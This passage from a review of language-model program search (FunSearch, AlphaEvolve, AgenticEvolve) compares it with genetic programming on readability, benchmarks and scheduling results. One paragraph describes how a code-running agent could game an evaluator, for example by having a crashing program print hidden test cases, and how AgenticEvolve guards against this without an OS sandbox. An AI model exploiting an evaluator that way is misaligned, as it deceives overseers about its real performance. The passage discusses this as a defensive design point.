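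They compared it with OpenEvolve and with an otherwise identical version without experiments. On bin packing and job scheduling, the agents with experiments produced the best programs on average with all three language models, on both the hidden test cases and new ones. They also needed far fewer formal evaluations, though whether they were cheaper depended on the model and the budget. The comparison is good evidence that experiments help, but it doesn't measure the value of the islands and the grid, because both versions had them.

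An agent that can run code has more ways to exploit an evaluator. In AgenticEvolve, Peng and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator and its test cases out of the folder where the experiments run. When a submitted program crashes, the agent learns the type of error and where it occurred, but doesn't see anything the program printed, because a program could print the hidden test cases for the agent to read. AgenticEvolve doesn't have a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which would protect the evaluator better than these precautions do.

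Other researchers give the agent still more control. Peng and colleagues describe two systems, ReASearch and SimpleEvol, that drop the separate search program and let a single agent decide what to test. They also cite a finding from a third system, Vesper, that using a given number of tokens to reason more about fewer programs works better than using them to test more programs.

### Frontier models without an evolutionary database

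By 2026, general-purpose models were solving some open problems without an evolutionary search system. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a computer can check. Some require a better construction than the best one published, as AlphaEvolve's problems do. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results by answering the question directly. Most models scored below 10%, even though the set includes some problems with known answers. For problems that require an exact formula, the check compares up to 20 digits, so a match is strong evidence but not proof.

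Wang and colleagues also list an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a system of polynomials can be inverted, that Claude Fable 5 found. Anyone can check it by exact calculation, so a program search might look for this kind of object. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) concludes that AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra had solved or substantially advanced several problems open for decades.

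The benchmark in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a better idea of how often the models fail than lists of successes do, because it fixes the problems and the budget in advance. It contains 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and a system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Each system gets one attempt of up to 72 hours at each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI systems with $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). By late October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved, but that count includes solutions by people and by other AI systems.

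These results show that AI models can now produce new mathematics without an evolutionary database. Whether a database would still help is unknown, because the Erdős benchmark compares AI models with one another and doesn't test the same model with and without a database. The models may also still rely on trial and error. In 72 hours a model can run code, discard an idea that fails and try another, so it may be doing much of the selection within a single attempt.

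Most of the Erdős problems also require a proof, which the FunSearch team had considered out of scope for their method. Success or failure on these problems is weak evidence of performance on tasks like data-centre scheduling. Someone usually has to run a scheduling rule on a company's jobs to find out how well it handles them, so a model that works without a database still needs an evaluator.

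## 2023–2026: are the programs easier to understand than those of genetic programming?

A program found by one of these searches is easier to maintain, learn from, or decide whether to trust on new data if the user understands it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point to two features of FunSearch that should make its programs easier to understand. Language models learn from code that people wrote, so they tend to write code with similar traits, and FunSearch also encourages short programs. They note that traditional genetic programming has no bias towards human-like code.

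The argument is plausible, since a model trained on millions of Python files would rarely write x % x instead of 1. But by "interpretable", Romera-Paredes and colleagues mean easier to read and understand than a list of numbers, not easier than a program from genetic programming. Written out, the admissible set behind FunSearch's best bound is a list of about 5.7 million numbers. Almost any program is easier to read than that, including a one-line formula from genetic programming.

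One of their experiments could have provided a closer comparison. In the version with random mutation, each edit inserted one operation and deleted each existing one with probability 0.1. A program with k operations therefore gained one and lost k/10 on average, so without selection its length would settle at around ten operations. These programs may well have been short enough to read, but the team compared them with the language models' programs only by score.

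### Names, constants and length

Code that looks familiar can still mislead. The function behind the 512-point cap set has a variable called `el_count`, which sounds like the number of elements in a vector but holds the number of zeros. The function also tests twice whether the entries at positions 1 and 7 match. If the vector contains a zero, a match first halves the score. The code then multiplies the score at every zero and adds 1 at every other entry, and at the end the same match multiplies the score by 1.5.

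Each of these steps is easy to follow, but their combined effect isn't obvious. The vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) has different entries at positions 1 and 7 and scores 177. Changing the last entry to 1 makes these entries match and lowers the score to 169.5. Only the first vector is in the final cap set. In vectors without zeros, the same match raises the score.

Constants cause a similar problem. The program that revealed the cap set symmetry uses the expression 0.98 ** (30 − (i % 4)) five times. Its value is always between 0.545 and 0.580, so despite looking elaborate, it is close to a fixed penalty with small differences that may break ties. The program also uses penalties of 6.3 and 2.2, and the symmetry doesn't explain those values.

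Comments written by a model can be wrong, as in AlphaEvolve's matrix program, or meaningless, as in the late Gemini probes. The comments in FunSearch's short packing rule are more helpful, but people added them.

Later systems also evolve much longer programs. OpenEvolve's default limit is 10,000 characters, or about 250 lines of 40 characters. By default, it also suggests simplifying programs longer than 500 characters, which is a mild form of parsimony pressure. Peng and colleagues turned this setting off for their comparison with AgenticEvolve because code length wasn't part of the score. The programs' readability therefore depends partly on the settings, as it does in genetic programming, where a penalty for length can keep formulas short.

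Two scheduling papers from 2026 differ on how interpretable the rules evolved by genetic programming are. *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) notes that the rules' symbolic structure can make them more interpretable than black-box models. Its method runs genetic programming first, then uses knowledge extracted from the finished rules to guide a language model that schedules the jobs. In *EvoDR*, Qiu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) list poor interpretability among the weaknesses of genetic programming. Both could be right, since an evolved formula can be clearer than a neural network and still be hard to follow.

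### Dispatching rules

Qiu and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly, on a factory problem based partly on data from a Chinese home-appliance manufacturer. The factory makes parts, assembles them into products and delivers an order only when all its products are ready. Each method evolved a dispatching rule to reduce tardiness, the total time by which orders are late.

Genetic programming could use the same information about orders and machines as the language models. Each method could test 200 rules in each of five runs. The language-model methods all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Ten problem instances were used for training and ten for testing. The table gives average tardiness, so lower is better.

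| Method | Training instances | Test instances |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest due date first (no search) | 8,909 | 5,005 |
| Genetic programming | 7,938 | 4,521 |
| Plain sampling from the model | 7,868 | 4,151 |
| FunSearch | 7,938 | 4,079 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 8,007 | 4,142 |
| EvoDR | 7,503 | 4,073 |

Genetic programming and FunSearch tied in training, but on the test instances the rules from genetic programming led to 11% more tardiness than FunSearch's. On three of the ten test instances, they did worse on average than taking the order with the earliest due date, a method that FunSearch's rules beat on all ten. This suggests that genetic programming fitted its rules too closely to the training instances. Plain sampling also did well on the test instances, so FunSearch's advantage probably comes from scheduling knowledge in the language model, not from the way FunSearch selects programs.

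Genetic programming normally starts with at least 500 programs, but here it had a population of six and a total budget of 200 programs. Its best run levelled off after about 70 rules, but a population that small has little variety. The comparison also measured only tardiness, so it provides no evidence for the claim about interpretability. The study that Qiu and colleagues cite for their genetic-programming baseline had itself used feature selection to evolve more interpretable rules.

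Another of their experiments tested the reviews in EvoDR, in which a second language model describes each rule's strengths and weaknesses and suggests an improvement. Average tardiness on a separate set of instances was 1,084 with these reviews, 1,107 with suggestions picked at random from a set, and 1,273 without any suggestions. Most of the benefit came from having some suggestion rather than from the analysis of the particular rule, so a convincing review is weak evidence that the model has understood why a rule works. However, each version was run only three times.

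### Formulas fitted to data

Symbolic regression allows a fairer comparison because both approaches produce formulas, which can be held to the same length limit. LLM-SR, a system from 2025, prompts a language model to write a formula with unknown constants as a short program, then fits the constants numerically. PySR, a widely used symbolic-regression tool, uses genetic programming to evolve several populations of expression trees.

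Peng and colleagues ran both on twelve benchmark equations from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, along with AgenticEvolve and SR-Scientist, a single agent with a data-analysis tool. They limited formulas to 30 nodes. They then refitted every method's candidates in the same way and chose each method's final formula by the same rule, which weighed error against length.

| Method | Exact structure | Exact, or with negligible extra terms |
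|---|---|---|
| PySR (genetic programming) | 1 | 1 |
| LLM-SR | 0 | 3 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 5 | 6 |
| SR-Scientist | 4 | 6 |
| AgenticEvolve | 6 | 11 |

A formula with the wrong structure can fit the data well and still misrepresent the process. PySR and LLM-SR each produced five such formulas, with a mean squared error below a thousandth of the variance outside the range of the training data. A reader could understand every term in them and draw the wrong conclusion about the physics.

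The difference between LLM-SR and PySR is small, and each method had only one run per equation. LLM-SR's formula had the lower error on eight equations and PySR's on four, all of them in physics. The twelve LLM-SR runs cost $111 in total. Letting the model analyse the data before proposing a formula, as AgenticEvolve and SR-Scientist do, produced the larger gain.

The only biology equation describes a population P with a growth rate that varies over time:

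dP/dt = P·(a + b·P + c·sin ωt)

The first two terms are the textbook model of growth in a limited environment, so a language model is likely to try them early. The frequency ω was the hard part to find because the standard fitting routine settled on a wrong value. AgenticEvolve's agents tried many frequencies, fitted the other constants at each one and wrote the best frequency into the program. PySR chose a formula with a different structure.

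SR-Scientist also found the equation, but its final version replaced t with t − sin(κ(t − 1))/κ, where κ is about 532. The extra term corrects for rounding in the stored time values and has nothing to do with biology. A reader who didn't know that might look for a second, very fast cycle in the population. AgenticEvolve found the exact versions of five equations during its search, but its final formulas for them included negligible extra terms. This minor bloat remained despite the length limit and the rule for choosing the final formula.

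### Complexity over a run

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, measured how code changes during a search. They studied Evolution of Heuristics and two versions of LLaMEA, which evolves whole optimisation algorithms, on bin packing, the travelling salesman problem and a standard set of numerical problems. Their measures included the number of tokens (names, numbers and symbols) in a program and its cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the code.

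The models tended to write more complex code as the search went on, and the extra complexity sometimes made the programs worse. This fits the definition of bloat, but the causes must differ from those in genetic programming, since a language model doesn't swap random branches between trees. One likely cause is the repeated prompting for improvements, because adding a step is an easy way to respond.

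van Stein and colleagues relied mainly on the token count because the instructions distorted some other measures. One version of LLaMEA, for example, tells the model to list every adjustable setting in the function's header, which raises the number of parameters whether or not the algorithm has become more complicated. The study compares language-model systems with one another, so it can't say whether their code grows faster or slower than the trees in genetic programming. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) uses similar measures to guide the search. It learns which features of the code go with good performance and steers new edits accordingly. This would simplify programs only where simpler ones score better.

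### Models of how people play

When researchers use an evolved program as a theory of behaviour, their main aim is a program they can read. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors. The data came from 300-round games that 411 people and four language models played against simple bots. The method follows a 2025 study in which Castro and colleagues used FunSearch to find models of human and animal behaviour.

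Wang and colleagues added a second score for simplicity, the Halstead effort, which estimates how hard a program is to understand. In its standard form it is

effort = (n₁/2) · (N₂/n₂) · (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(n₁ + n₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different ones. Ignoring brackets, a·b + a·c has an effort of about 21.7, and the equivalent a·(b + c) has about 11.6. The measure rewards removing repetition, but it treats the constants 0.5 and 6.3 alike and takes no account of whether a name or comment is misleading.

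For each player, the team chose the simplest program whose accuracy, the average probability it gave to the moves actually played, was within 0.005 of the best. The programs for people and for the strongest language models differ in how they represent the opponent. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move, which takes three numbers. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps separate counts for each previous move, which takes nine numbers, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses 27. The team suggests that these models win more often than people because they track their opponents in more detail.

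Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses, not as accounts of what happens inside a player. The predictions support some of the differences between programs better than others. The human program predicted the language models' moves clearly less well than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. But the programs for GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models were nearly interchangeable, with accuracy differing by at most 0.017. The increase from nine numbers to 27 therefore means less than a reader of the code might assume.

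The evolved programs predicted moves better than a standard model from behavioural game theory and at least as well as a neural network. This is a good argument for using programs instead of neural networks, but the baselines didn't include genetic programming, which might also have found short programs if it had used the same simplicity score.

### A packing rule derived from measurements

One of AgenticEvolve's runs on bin packing produced a rule with a clear reason behind it. The items and bins had the same sizes as in FunSearch's OR-Library tests. Before submitting anything, the agent simulated 400 streams of items and found that 58% of the space wasted by best fit was in gaps smaller than 20 units, which no item can fill. It then estimated U(L), the space that would eventually remain empty in a bin with L units free. U(L) equals L when L is below 20, but is between 7 and 11 when L is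 above 20 because later items usually fill most of the space.

Putting an item of size s into a bin changes the expected waste from U(L) to U(L − s), so the rule gives each bin the score

U(L) − U(L − s)

with a small bonus for tight fits to break ties. Suppose U is 9 everywhere above 20 and an item of size 30 arrives. A bin with 32 units free scores 9 − 2 = 7, and one with 60 free scores 9 − 9 = 0, so the item goes into the tighter bin. If the tighter bin has 42 free instead, it scores 9 − 12 = −3, and the item goes into the roomier one. FunSearch's short rule makes the same choices in both cases, but a reader has to work them out from a fourth power and the constant 1000.

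This rule reduced the excess over the lower bound from 6.55% to 5.39% on the hidden test streams. Users can also predict when it will fail. If smaller items start to arrive, gaps below 20 become useful and someone has to measure U again. However, the explanation comes from the agent's experiments, and a user could easily lose it by keeping only the final program, with its table of 13 tuned numbers.

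The same study compared AgenticEvolve with two other systems, and four of the 90 final programs from the three systems are harder to understand. These four tune their own constants when they start, for as long as a time limit allows. Reading the code therefore doesn't reveal which constants they will use, and their behaviour can depend on how busy the computer is.

### Readable, explained and instructive programs

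| Program | Readable | Explained | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite antenna (genetic programming) | Yes | No | None reported |
| Program for 792-vector admissible set (FunSearch) | Yes | The symmetry, but not the constants | Yes, it led to larger sets |
| Short packing rule (FunSearch) | Yes | Largely, including its failure when the units change | Partly, through a strategy it shares with other rules |
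| Threshold packing rule (FunSearch) | Yes | Yes | Yes, it led to the two-threshold rule |
| Weibull packing rule (FunSearch) | Yes | Roughly, after experiments | Doubtful |
| Search program for matrix schemes (AlphaEvolve) | Yes | No | No, but the scheme it found was |
| Data-centre scheduling rule (AlphaEvolve) | Yes | Partly | None reported |
| Encryption code (AlphaEvolve) | Yes | Yes | None reported |
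| First 3D Nikodym construction (AlphaEvolve) | With difficulty | Only after people simplified it | Yes, it led to a paper by Tao |
| Final Gemini probe (AlphaEvolve) | Partly, despite odd comments | Partly | None reported |
| Rock-paper-scissors models (AlphaEvolve) | Yes | Partly | They suggested a hypothesis |

Nearly all of these programs are readable, including the one from genetic programming, so readability barely distinguishes the two methods. Fewer have been explained, and explaining them often took extra work, such as algebra, experiments or writing a simpler version by hand. Researchers also chose which programs to publish and study, so these may be easier to understand than the average program that a search produces.

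### A test with readers

None of the comparisons above tested whether readers could predict what an evolved program would do. Herrmann and Pallez came closest with their study of the packing rules, but they were the only readers and already knew that the rules beat best fit.

A fair test could use online bin packing. Language-model search and genetic programming would get the same skeleton, evaluator, training streams, operations, inputs and size limit (say, 30 nodes). They would also need comparable budgets, which is harder to arrange. A language-model run with 200 samples cost Qiu and colleagues about $0.19, whereas genetic programming needs no paid model calls but normally tests thousands of programs. Researchers could run the test once with equal numbers of evaluations and once with equal spending. They should then compare programs with similar scores. Otherwise, readers might find one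 group easier to predict just because its rules are better.

To test whether a rule is readable, each reader would see it and predict which bin it will choose for a given item. To test whether it is explained, the reader would then predict on which of two new workloads the rule will do worse than best fit. One workload might have smaller items, and the other might multiply all the sizes by ten. Half the readers should get versions with neutral variable names and no comments. If the language model's rules lose their advantage in that form, the advantage came from the names and comments rather than the logic. Another group should see only examples of the rule's decisions, to show how much reading the code adds.

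Such a test would not have to be very large. Suppose readers predict failures correctly 60% of the time for one method and 75% for the other. The number of answers needed per method, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

The real number would be higher, because answers from the same reader or about the same program are not independent. The programs should also come from many separate runs, since one unusually clear rule could otherwise decide the result.

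This design works only for short functions. AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines. Standard genetic programming has no real counterpart to these, so the natural comparison is with human-written code of similar length and performance.
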